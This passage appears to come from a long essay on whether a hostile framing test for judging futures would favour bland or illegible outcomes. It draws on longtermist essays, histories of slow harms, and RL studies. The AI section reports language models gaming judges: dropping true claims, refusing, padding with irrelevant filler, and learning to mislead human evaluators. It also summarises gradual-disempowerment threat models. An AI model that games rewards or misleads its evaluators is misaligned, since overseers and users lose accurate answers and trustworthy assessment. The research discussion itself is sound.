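The research organization Forethought published a series of essays about absences of this kind. In the opening essay, *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that a future without catastrophe would be only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then gain 20 percent of a future worth 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72 percent, 36 times as much. One commenter on the series thought that survival was much less likely, because advanced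 AI may be very hard to control. With a 20 percent chance of survival, the ratio falls to a little over 2.

The low figure of 10 percent needs defending because a future without catastrophe could be very pleasant. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even the common-sense utopia could lack most of what was possible. A liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. It might fill the future with nearly identical lives, or design its descendants to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. If the inhabitants were perfectly content, a hostile describer would have no complaints to quote.

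Their toy model shows how lacking one good thing could matter so much. It scores a future at random between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiplies the scores to get the future's value. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03, and about one future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on diversity is also worth about 0.03, although the worst a describer could say of it is that people's lives are much alike. An evaluator who approved of Future C would probably accept that sameness.

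*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that no factor in the model can fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one where people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. This omission matters here because misery is usually easier to describe than a missing good, so the test would be more likely to catch it.

The model also treats the factors as independent. Moorhouse acknowledges in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that the average future would be much better if the factors tended to rise and fall together. If all five always had the same score, the average value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03. Carl Shulman argues there that if value is so fragile, fixing one factor will leave many others wrong, so it is better to protect the futures in which things tend to go right together. MacAskill replies that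 this is true if there are a hundred factors, but may not be if there are five.

Another reader, drawing on the philosopher Gerald Gaus, asked why anyone should aim for a remote ideal they will probably miss when they could keep improving the society they have. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse answers that people pursuing either aim will often have reason to take the same actions. He also concedes that measuring everything against the best feasible future can make a wonderful world sound barren. The joy and freedom in a common-sense utopia would be real even if it achieved a tiny fraction of what was possible.

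An evaluator who judges such a future on its own can't tell whether a better one was available. A describer could mention, for instance, that people in another candidate future share memories with their friends, but someone who has never shared a memory may not feel they are missing much.

A rare outcome can still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A search that uses this test also has a target, but the target is approval, and people already approve of a common-sense utopia.

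### Harms that arrive slowly

Rob Nixon's *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) is about harms that unfold gradually and out of sight, and that people therefore seldom regard as violence. His examples include climate change, deforestation and the toxic remains of wars. Such harms usually get less attention than explosions and burning buildings. Many of the victims are poor, which makes it easier for others to ignore them.

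A family whose well is poisoned can picture the harm clearly but may lack an audience, or the evidence to prove who did it. Some of the difficulty of picturing a harm therefore lies with the evaluators, and would shrink if the panel included people from the places where the harm falls. For a future, this would mean having someone speak for people who don't yet exist, and who might have grown used to the damage.

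The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual failure in the first part of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than at pursuing what they actually want, such as preventing crime. As AI systems become more powerful, the measurable goals increasingly shape society. Reports of satisfaction may rise while lives get worse, and people lose the ability to tell. Some sense that something is wrong, but there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

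The economist Robin Hanson objected that this is a familiar problem. People have always relied on agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and managers, and he argued that economic research on these relationships gives little reason to expect disaster when the agents get smarter. This is a serious objection, because societies often notice that a measure has failed and replace it. That is less reassuring if AI systems change faster than people can revise the measures, or influence the people revising them.

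*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss that doesn't require any AI system to deceive anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Governments that live off oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their taxpayers and often give them less say. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, as when a company replaces an expensive department with AI, so people may lose control gradually rather than on any particular day.

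Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would happen if each AI system reliably did what its user intended. People would then have excellent advisers who could warn them about the trend and help them resist it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a warning may not be enough, because a company or country that holds back can lose to one that does not. It is an open question how often competition would push people to act against such warnings, and neither side has much direct evidence.

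Evaluators in the framing-invariance test might judge these futures better than the people living in them. The inhabitants see one small change after another, but a describer with access to the whole future can skip to the end and write, "In a hundred years, people will have no say in how anything is run." That sentence is short and clear, and most evaluators would reject the future it describes. Gradual change makes a harm hard to notice for people who judge it year by year, but much less so for evaluators who can read about the last year first, unless the result also sounds tolerable, as it does in Future D.

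### Harms spread thin

Leaded gasoline slightly harmed a very large number of people. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that it lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, or between two and three points per person. Almost nobody can identify a job they lost or a mistake they made as a result.

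A describer can present the same damage as two or three points per person, which sounds minor, or as 824 million points in total, which sounds enormous. Hostile describers can always choose the total, so the test gives them a reasonable way to attack thinly spread harms. But totals work equally well against good futures. If boating accidents kill people at the same rate in a population of a hundred billion as in one of one billion, the larger population will have a hundred times as many deaths, and its size will look like a fault even though each person is just as safe.

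Some philosophers also deny that small harms to many people must add up to a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him no matter how many people are watching. An evaluator who agrees might calmly accept a future with a billion tiny losses, and if Scanlon is right, that need not be an error. His argument is easier to accept for fifteen minutes of football than for exposure to lead, which could leave some people who had been coping unable to cope.

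### Harms without a name

People sometimes lack a concept for what is happening to them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she struggled to explain why she had left and cited personal reasons. The office turned her down. She then met other women with similar experiences, and they settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker argues that groups with little power have less influence over the concepts a society shares, so those concepts are more likely to leave out their experiences.

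Rebecca Mason replied in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that women like Wood could understand what men were doing to them but lacked a way of saying it that other people would take seriously. On this reading, a describer in 1970 could already have written a concrete scene such as "Her boss kept touching her, so she quit". The new term let people see thousands of such scenes as one problem. Without it, a panel might read that sentence as a story about one bad employer and approve of the society he lived in.

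Evan Williams argues more broadly in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that people today are probably guilty of some enormous wrong without knowing it. Almost every past society was, though its members generally thought they were behaving well. There are also many ways to go wrong. A society with a 95 percent chance of getting each of fifteen independent moral questions right has only about a 46 percent chance of getting them all right.

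The figure would be higher if the answers were correlated. A deeper objection is that many enslaved people knew slavery was wrong, and some said so at great risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill maintain that past wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims, which is plausible for some customs but much less so for slavery. A panel that includes victims who recognize the harm has a good chance of catching it. If nobody recognizes it, every framing will reach readers with the same blind spot.

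One could try to fill the gap by recruiting describers with very different moral views, but Moorhouse and MacAskill show that such a group would already find many catastrophes in the present. An opponent of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, a socialist to extreme inequality, and many religious believers to the spread of atheism. Hardly any future would pass if the evaluators took every such framing seriously, but if they dismissed the ones that seemed strange to them, they might dismiss the one that later generations will think was right.

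### What Rachel Carson's success shows

The best reply to this is that skilled writers have made such harms vivid. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) was about pesticides, whose effects were slow, widespread and mostly invisible. It opens with a pleasant American town where the birds vanish, animals sicken and children die. Later, Carson explains how DDT could kill robins. Workers sprayed elms to control the beetles that carry Dutch elm disease, the leaves fell, earthworms ate the leaves, and robins ate the worms. President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her concerns in 1963, and the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

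If Carson could do this for pesticides, a hostile describer might do it for almost any harm. Her example also suggests that the describer would not have to break the rule against false framings. Carson told her readers that the town in her opening did not exist, though each of its disasters had happened somewhere. A describer could not present such a town as a true account of a particular future, but could include harms that were real, as the deaths of the robins were.

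It is less clear that the harm could have been described all along. DDT went on sale to the American public in 1945. Carson offered a magazine an article about it that year, but the magazine declined. She began work on the book in 1958 and took about four years to finish it. By then, scientists had counted dead birds and traced the poison through the worms. Even a gifted writer could not have described those findings in 1945. Other evidence came only in 1967, when the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe reported that the eggshells of birds of prey had become thinner, which helped explain why so many of their eggs were failing.

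Describers in the framing-invariance test would have an advantage over Carson, because the dead robins would already be in the record of the candidate future. But they would still have to know to check the robins. Carson and the scientists she relied on were alerted by people who had noticed something wrong in their own gardens. A describer with a record of an entire future would have no one to alert them, and the record would contain far more facts than anyone could read.

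The history of leaded gasoline suggests that even an early description of a harm can fail to prevent it. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognized the danger. He was largely right, but the United States did not finish removing lead from ordinary road fuel until 1996. The harm could be described from the start, and what changed was mainly the strength of the evidence, along with the cost of giving up the fuel.

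People also remember Carson because she succeeded. They would not think of a harm that no writer ever managed to make vivid, so we can learn little from a list of successes about how often writers fail. Her subject also helped her. Nearly all her readers had heard birds, so they could easily feel the absence when they read her title and imagined a spring without birdsong. The absence of shared memories would be harder to feel.

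Even if a writer like Carson could eventually describe every harm, a search might end before that happened. If the search narrowed a million candidates to a thousand finalists, and each took a gifted writer four years to describe, the job would require 4,000 years of work. AI describers could shorten it enormously, but only if they can recognize which facts about a strange future should trouble people, who may not yet have the concepts to say why.

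## Evidence from language models trained to avoid objections

Nobody has run a large search over whole futures, but developers of language models routinely run a related search. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge, usually another model, scores them. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

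If the judge gives credit only to answers it finds no fault with, the training resembles a framing-invariance test, because one objection is enough to fail an answer, however good the rest of it is. If the argument about futures holds here, a model trained this way will start leaving things out, since it can't be wrong about claims it doesn't make. Several research groups have measured whether this happens, with mixed results.

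### One unsupported claim fails the answer

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a judge that split each long answer into claims and checked them against reference documents. An answer earned one point if the documents supported every claim and zero otherwise.

The clearest result came from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when the judge scored only the final answer and not the reasoning. On LongFact, a set of questions that need long factual answers, the share of fully accurate answers rose from 38.0 to 74.7 percent, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 11.2.

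The share of claims that were correct also rose, from 89.9 to 96.2 percent. Together these figures imply that the average answer went from about 20 true claims and 2 false ones to about 11 true claims and fewer than 0.5 false ones, a loss of roughly five true claims for every false one removed.

The incentive is the same as in the earlier model that counted a future's risky features. If each claim had an independent 89.9 percent chance of being right, an answer with 22.6 claims would be fully accurate about 9 percent of the time, and one with 11.2 claims about 30 percent. The untrained model's answers were fully accurate 38 percent of the time, so its errors must have clustered in certain answers. This clustering weakens the incentive to cut claims but doesn't remove it.

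Wang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting up to 0.2 points from answers with little information. But a perfect score was worth a full point, so cutting an answer to the bare minimum still gained points on average whenever it raised the chance of a perfect score by more than 20 percentage points.

The researchers also tried two other remedies. One rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the original model's answer, but the number of claims barely changed. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy, but the researchers suspect that it still preferred the short answers because the long ones contained so many errors. The other remedy rewarded the model for matching the number of claims the original model had made. This made the answers longer again, but they were less accurate than those from either of the other methods.

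The model could also avoid errors by refusing to answer. On requests for biographies, the share of fully accurate responses rose from 5 to 44 percent after training. But a response with no claims counted as accurate, and the trained model refused about 30 percent of the requests, so refusals could account for most of the improvement. A framing-invariance test has the same weakness if the people running it treat the absence of objections as approval.

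Refusing to answer seems easier to learn than answering correctly. When the researchers trained a second model, MiMo-7B, its wrong answers to trivia questions fell sharply in the first 40 steps of training, while its right answers hardly increased until later. In the short-answer part of the training, "I don't know" earned 0.1 points and a wrong answer earned nothing, so the model could raise its score immediately by replacing wrong answers with "I don't know", even if it got no more questions right.

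The amount of detail lost depended on the setup. MiMo-7B went from 23.3 to 15.9 claims per LongFact answer, while the share of its answers that were fully accurate rose from 32.0 to 43.0 percent. When the judge also scored a summary of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, that model kept 14.7 claims per answer, and 73.0 percent of its answers were fully accurate. In the first version, it had kept 3.5 fewer claims per answer with almost the same accuracy, so it had probably cut more than it needed to.

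### Answers that kept their detail

A model trained under a strict judge can still give detailed answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) also gave an answer one point if it contained no errors and zero otherwise. The share of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3 percent, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On short questions the model said "I don't know" more often, but its accuracy mostly held up when the researchers told it to guess, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge.

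Their training differed from that of Wang and colleagues in at least three ways. It included a penalty for drifting from the original model, a penalty that Wang and colleagues had removed. The researchers also stopped training if performance on any of ten tests of general ability dropped by more than 10 percent. And their judge failed an answer only if the documents contradicted it, whereas Wang and colleagues' judge failed any claim the documents did not support. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is hard to say which preserved the detail.

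The difference between contradicted and unsupported claims matters for futures that are hard to describe. If only contradicted claims count as errors, training does less to discourage obscure but true claims, but it also does more to encourage claims that nobody can check. The model does not seem to have come to rely much on such claims, because its errors still fell when the researchers evaluated the finished model by the stricter standard, which required evidence for each claim.

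*RLAC*, a method that trains a second model as a hostile critic, matches the framing-invariance test even more closely. After the first model writes an answer, the critic picks out a likely error, and an outside checker decides whether the critic is right. The first model earns a point only if the critic fails to find a real error. *RLAC* (2025) expresses this goal as a minimum over all the criteria an answer has to meet, so an answer's score is its score on the criterion it meets least well.

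In one experiment, the researchers told models to write biographies of exactly eight sentences, which kept them from avoiding errors the easiest way, by writing less. With Qwen3-8B, the average number of true claims rose slightly, from 22.5 to 24.3, and the average number of false ones fell from 12.0 to 3.0. The model still made fewer claims overall, about 27 instead of 34, but nearly all the ones it dropped seem to have been false. The test was small, covering 50 people, and a model that must write eight sentences has less room to be evasive than one that can choose its own length.

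### True claims that miss the point

A model can also avoid errors by saying plenty of true things that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of its model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. The model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of true statements about immigration law, which leaves a judge that looks only for false claims with nothing to object to.

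They also report that models rewarded only for accuracy wrote much shorter answers, because it is easier to state one correct fact than fifty. But when they later switched parts of the reward on and off, the accuracy reward alone produced more detail. In the table, the win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| What the reward included | Claims supported by evidence | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
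|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made answers more accurate and more detailed, but the judge liked them less. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, because the model included more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The problem went away when the researchers added a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. This lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

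One reason the accuracy reward did not shorten answers may be its formula, which divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. The researchers added the one to avoid dividing by zero, but it means that an answer with a single supported claim and no others scores only 0.5, while ten supported claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. The formula therefore rewards adding supported claims even when the reward for detail is off.

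An earlier stage of the same project fits the original prediction better. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had a model write ten answers to each question, then trained it to imitate the most accurate one. The average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This would be expected if the most accurate of ten answers tends to be one of the less detailed ones, but this stage also taught the model a new format for its reasoning, which could have affected the length of its answers.

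*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with all of these results. The team could not fully reproduce the published results of any of five methods for making models more accurate, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. When they applied each method to the same model and tested it on the same questions, none was clearly better than the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one result that came from extremely short answers.

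They call claims "filler claims" if they are true but do not address the prompt. Such claims appeared in 36 percent of the biographies written by their version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model, and biographies with more filler tended to earn a higher reward. This shows that the reward has a loophole, but it is weak evidence that training taught the model to use it. Removing the filler cut supported claims per biography by about the same proportion in both models, from 10.1 to 9.0 in the trained model and from 12.0 to 10.6 in the untrained one. On a more varied set of questions, the trained model lost 25 percent of its supported claims and the untrained one lost 20 percent.

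Their version also had only a tenth of the original training, so it might have exploited the loophole more if trained for longer. But they probably overcounted filler. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with only 55 percent of the automatic decisions to reject a claim as irrelevant.

The extremely short answers came from FAITH, a method whose developers trained a model on questions with brief correct answers. When asked for a biography, the model usually wrote a single word. It averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest accuracy of any method, 37 percent. The developers' scoring gave credit for short answers, although they did not intend to penalize long ones, and the accuracy measure then made the result look like an improvement.

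### Rewarding coverage instead

The pressure reverses when the judge rewards what an answer includes. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, each with a list of points a good answer should cover. The judge scored an answer by how many of these points it covered, with more weight on the important ones.

The trained model covered 35.7 percent of the points, up from 22.6 percent, but its answers became almost four times as long. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6 to 25.5 percent. When a separate judge compared the answers without using the lists, it chose the trained model's answer over the original model's only 3.1 percent of the time.

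This resembles the pressure that produces dazzling marketing worlds more than the pressure that produces bland ones. A model that gains from every good point and loses little from a bad one will keep adding material. Most items on the lists required something to be present, and fewer than one in ten required something to be absent. After training, the model met more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second.

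Obvious fixes did little to raise the win rate. Giving more weight to the items about what to leave out raised it only to 8.5 percent. Adding two general items to every list, one asking for correct answers and the other for answers without padding, raised it to 4.3 percent.

Training worked when the reward gave coverage and precision comparable importance. Ryu and colleagues measured precision as the share of sentences that were correct and necessary, and combined it with coverage using a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. For example, a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18. A model trained on this score covered 32.5 percent of the points, wrote answers less than half as long as those of the model trained on the coverage reward, and won 68.0 percent of comparisons with the original model. A model trained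 on the ordinary average covered only 26.2 percent, because it could make up for missing points with extra precision.

The effect was also milder on science questions, where rewarding coverage alone made answers about two-thirds longer and resulted in a win rate of 38.6 percent.

These experiments suggest that strictness alone doesn't predict what a search will favor. A search can produce thin or irrelevant answers when the judge counts only errors, and bloated ones when it counts only good points. The framing-invariance test counts only objections, so it resembles the first kind of judge. But evaluators can also object that a future lacks something, and the more they do, the more the test also rewards coverage. Future C passes only because the evaluator doesn't object to its lack of discoveries.

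### Groups of judges

A test with many framings should be harder to game than a single judgment. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea with reward models, which learn from examples to predict how good people will find an answer. A language model trained against one reward model can learn to raise its score without writing better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. The paper tested whether using groups of five reward models would reduce this, since the others might not overrate the same answers that one does.

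Groups of reward models helped, especially when the researchers built each member from scratch instead of making five versions of the same underlying model. In one test, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. A larger judge model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with a group that shared an underlying model, and 90 percent with a group built separately from scratch.

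They also compared ways of combining the five scores. Using the lowest score, the rule closest to requiring approval under every framing, generally did worse than the alternatives. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement did about as well as a plain average. Both cautious rules did slightly better than the average when the reward models were small and less reliable, but none of the differences were large. This is some evidence against relying on the worst judgment, at least when the judges make many random errors.

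Groups of reward models failed when every model in the group gave high scores to the same trick. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of answers were lists. After training, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In a third task, which aimed for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and the proportion of numbers in them fell quickly. Numbers are easy to get wrong, so a summary without them gives a fact-checker less to contradict. Groups were also less useful on this task, probably because all the reward models responded similarly to short, vague summaries.

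Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but make similar mistakes about answers unlike anything in it. Training pushes a language model toward these unfamiliar answers. A search over strange futures might likewise present a panel with futures that none of its members has relevant experience of, and they could agree closely for that reason. This is a practical case of the shared error in Afrin and Shihab's proof.

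The disappearing numbers from 2023 look like an early form of what happened to the claims in Wang and colleagues' experiments two years later. The later judge was a much more capable model that checked each claim separately, but better fact-checking did not remove the advantage of saying less. Since then, the more successful remedies have involved scoring a different quality, such as relevance, instead of adding more judges of the same quality.

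### A dispute about hidden errors

Thin answers resemble bland futures. A separate, more contested experiment examined something closer to illegible futures. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model to win approval can make its mistakes harder for people to find, even if nobody intends this.

Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and ten programming students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each program. Training the models raised people's approval of their work by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. The share of people who accepted a wrong answer about a passage rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one version of the experiment and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in another. For incorrect programs, it rose from 29.6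 to 47.9 percent.

The faulty programs had also become more tangled, with fewer of the small named parts that help a reader follow the logic. People who couldn't understand a program could only run a few simple tests, which it often passed. Models trained on whether the work was actually correct misled people much less, so the researchers blame flaws in the training signal. This would be a measured example of a search making its results harder to understand.

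Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from faults in the experiment. In the experiments with passages, the judge that scored the model during training never received the passage. The model usually received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore teach the model to sound convincing even when it lacked the information to answer correctly.

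They then repeated one of the three versions of the experiment with the full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50 percent. In another run they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again. The model learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as its score rose, so missing information can't fully explain the original result.

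Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming experiment. They did find that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short and that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense code, which would be a more ordinary reason for the loss of readability. They report that the original researchers replied that the missing information was deliberate, since real judges often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. They do not dispute that training for approval can create a reason to mislead people.

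Nobody has shown that the measurements of what people accepted were wrong, but there is doubt about whether ordinary training would produce models like the ones those people judged. The experiment's supposed fault, that the judges never saw the passage, is realistic for the framing-invariance test, because an evaluator who reads short descriptions of a future is in much the same position. If Chandna and colleagues are right, a search is more likely to produce good results when the evaluator can check them, and an evaluator can't check illegible futures.

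### How far answers resemble futures

Shortening an answer changes only a description of the world, so these models produced bland descriptions, not bland futures. The experiments show how optimization pressure can work, but they do not show that it would do the same harm in a search over futures.

The objections also differ in kind. Removing a false claim improves an answer. A death on an expedition in Future B is a loss, but it may come with a way of life worth having. These experiments therefore support the premises that one refusal is enough and that a search keeps what passes. They provide little evidence about whether the futures that attract objections tend to be good or bad, which made the largest difference in the toy model.

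The comparison may understate the problem in one respect. The researchers could tell when answers had become thin by counting their claims, and when they had become irrelevant by comparing them with the questions. The remedies depended on similar aids, such as a list of important points or the original model's answer. A future doesn't answer a question, and a list of everything a good future should contain would leave out whatever nobody has thought of yet, such as shared memories.

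Most of these experiments also used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A more capable model can include more detail without making mistakes, so it may leave less out. But it may also be better at finding answers that a judge can't fault. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

Nothing in the training of these models corresponds to a future that is hard to picture. The judges used in training checked claims against documents or looked for required points, so they would have scored a dull sentence about a thousand deaths the same as a vivid one if both were true. Evidence about how people respond to vividness has to come from settings where people do the judging.

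## Evidence from people and institutions under hostile scrutiny

Politicians, companies and toll authorities all face people who may object to what they do. If pressure to avoid objections favors futures that are hard to criticize, the same pressure should affect their choices. They can respond by changing what they do or only how they describe it. To support the argument about futures, we need evidence that they change what they do, since a hostile critic can undo a change in wording by describing the same action differently.

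### Tolls that drivers stopped noticing

A driver who pays a toll in cash has to stop, find the money and hand it over. With electronic collection, a device pays automatically as the car passes. The toll is as easy to state as before but harder to picture, because the driver no longer hands over any money.

*E-ZTAX* (Finkelstein, 2009) examined whether electronic toll collection led to higher tolls. Finkelstein gathered records from 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels, covering 50 years on average. By 2005, 87 of them had introduced electronic collection, in different years, so she could compare those that had switched with those that had not.

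Drivers who paid electronically were much less likely to know the toll than drivers who paid cash. Among 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show, 85 percent of electronic payers got the toll wrong, compared with 31 percent of cash payers. A survey of regular commuters from New Jersey to New York found a similar gap, with 83 percent of electronic payers and 40 percent of cash payers getting it wrong.

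After a facility adopted electronic collection, its toll rose about 1.5 percentage points more per year than it otherwise would have. The average toll had been rising by only 2 percent a year, slower than inflation. Finkelstein estimates that once electronic payments had reached their usual level of about 60 percent, tolls were 20 to 40 percent higher than they would have been with cash alone.

The best evidence that drivers' inattention was responsible comes from elections. Toll increases were about 75 percent smaller in state election years under cash collection, but this difference disappeared under electronic collection. The change between the two systems is statistically clear for years when only the legislature was up for election, but not for years when voters also chose a governor.

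Finkelstein also checked several other explanations. If tolls rose because drivers were willing to pay more to avoid queuing, they should have risen most on roads with many toll booths, such as the Garden State Parkway, where a driver going the whole length in 1985 paid eleven times. She found weak evidence of the opposite. Tolls also hardly changed at 40 bridges and tunnels that had halved the number of stops by collecting in only one direction. Renovation projects did not explain the increases either, and savings on toll collectors' wages gave the authorities no obvious reason to charge more. But she could not separate the effect of more drivers paying electronically from a steady upward trend that began when a facility switched to electronic collection.

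Drivers who paid electronically seem to have lost the ability to notice when tolls changed. Traffic also became less sensitive to tolls as electronic payment spread. The surveys suggest that tolls did not rise because drivers thought they were paying less. In Massachusetts, electronic payers who got the toll wrong overestimated it by $1.33 on average, although the average toll was about $1.15.

Here the policy itself changed, and nobody had to design the system to hide anything. Facilities had ordinary reasons to adopt electronic collection, such as lower labor costs and less congestion. Whether the change was bad is less clear. Drivers may have been better off if the money paid for better roads, but Finkelstein could not find enough data on how the authorities spent it.

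A framing-invariance test might have resisted the toll increases better than elections did. A describer can state a toll in one sentence, and drivers who still paid cash knew what they were paying. Their tolls went up too, because authorities had to keep cash and electronic rates close together to encourage electronic payment. Cash payers were too few to stop the increases at the polls, but an objection from just one of them would count in a test where a single refusal is enough to reject a proposal.

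### Companies that avoid a list of words

American public companies must file regular financial reports, and investment firms increasingly use software to judge their tone. For years, the standard method was to count how often a report used words listed as negative in a general dictionary from Harvard. Nearly three-quarters of those words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for financial reports, which many investors and academics adopted.

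Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, used the new list to test whether companies write for software. They estimated how many machines read each company's reports by counting downloads from computers that fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. Companies with many machine readers and those with few showed similar trends in their use of words from the two lists before 2011, but diverged afterward. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with about 10 fewer words from the new list per 10,000 words, or roughly 5 percent of the average.

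Use of words from the Harvard list did not fall in the same way, and by one estimate it rose. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that managers were replacing words on the new list with synonyms on the old one. Across all companies, the words that declined most included "restatement", "misstatement", "alleged" and "omitted", which each became 10 to 35 percent less common.

Companies may also have had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded. The result held when the researchers accounted for dismissals of chief executives, corrections to past accounts and restructurings, but there are many other kinds of bad news. The Harvard list gives a better reason to doubt this explanation, because a company whose business had improved should have used fewer negative words from both lists.

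These companies produced slightly blander accounts of themselves, and there is no evidence that they changed how they ran their businesses. A hostile describer with access to the facts could put the word "misstatement" back. Lawsuits already seem to limit these cuts, since companies in the industries with the highest risk of litigation cut negative words less than others did. Companies that were about to raise money from investors cut them more.

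The same study provides some evidence against the idea that scrutiny makes things illegible. Companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process, for example by laying out tables more clearly. They had good reason to, because investors who rely on software can only act on what it can read. Scott's tax officials preferred legible villages for much the same reason. But companies whose prose was harder to follow were less likely to make a large improvement of this kind, so some may have preferred to stay obscure.

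Companies also adapted to more capable software. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that considers how the words in a sentence relate to each other. The share of sentences that BERT classed as negative then fell more at companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI than at other companies. That comparison covers only about a year after the release, so it is weaker than the evidence from the word list.

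### Candidates who leave their positions vague

Politicians may have more to gain from vagueness than companies do, because voters disagree about what they want. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), Shepsle modeled a vague candidate as a lottery over the policies the candidate might carry out.

Suppose that government spending runs from 1 to 7 and a voter wants 2. One candidate promises 4, while a vague rival is equally likely to deliver 2 or 6. The best choice depends on how the voter feels about near misses and distant ones:

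| Voter | Value of 2 | Value of 4 | Value of 6 | Precise candidate | Vague candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about getting exactly 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Accepts a near miss but dreads a distant one | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Shepsle's explanation for why vagueness wins votes depends on voters who are willing to gamble, like the one in the top row. Callander and Wilson (2008) object in *Context Dependent Voting* that real voters are, on average, somewhat risk-averse.

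In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) asked 1,001 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates with different positions on government services. One candidate in each pair took a precise position on a seven-point scale. The other took a vague position that covered three points, such as promising to increase services without saying by how much. Half of the participants saw party labels.

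The vague candidates won about half the time, with or without party labels. The researchers also showed people matched pairs in which the vague candidate instead took a precise position in the middle of the same range. Compared with that precise position, vagueness gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without party labels, which could easily be chance, and 2.1 points with them, a borderline result.

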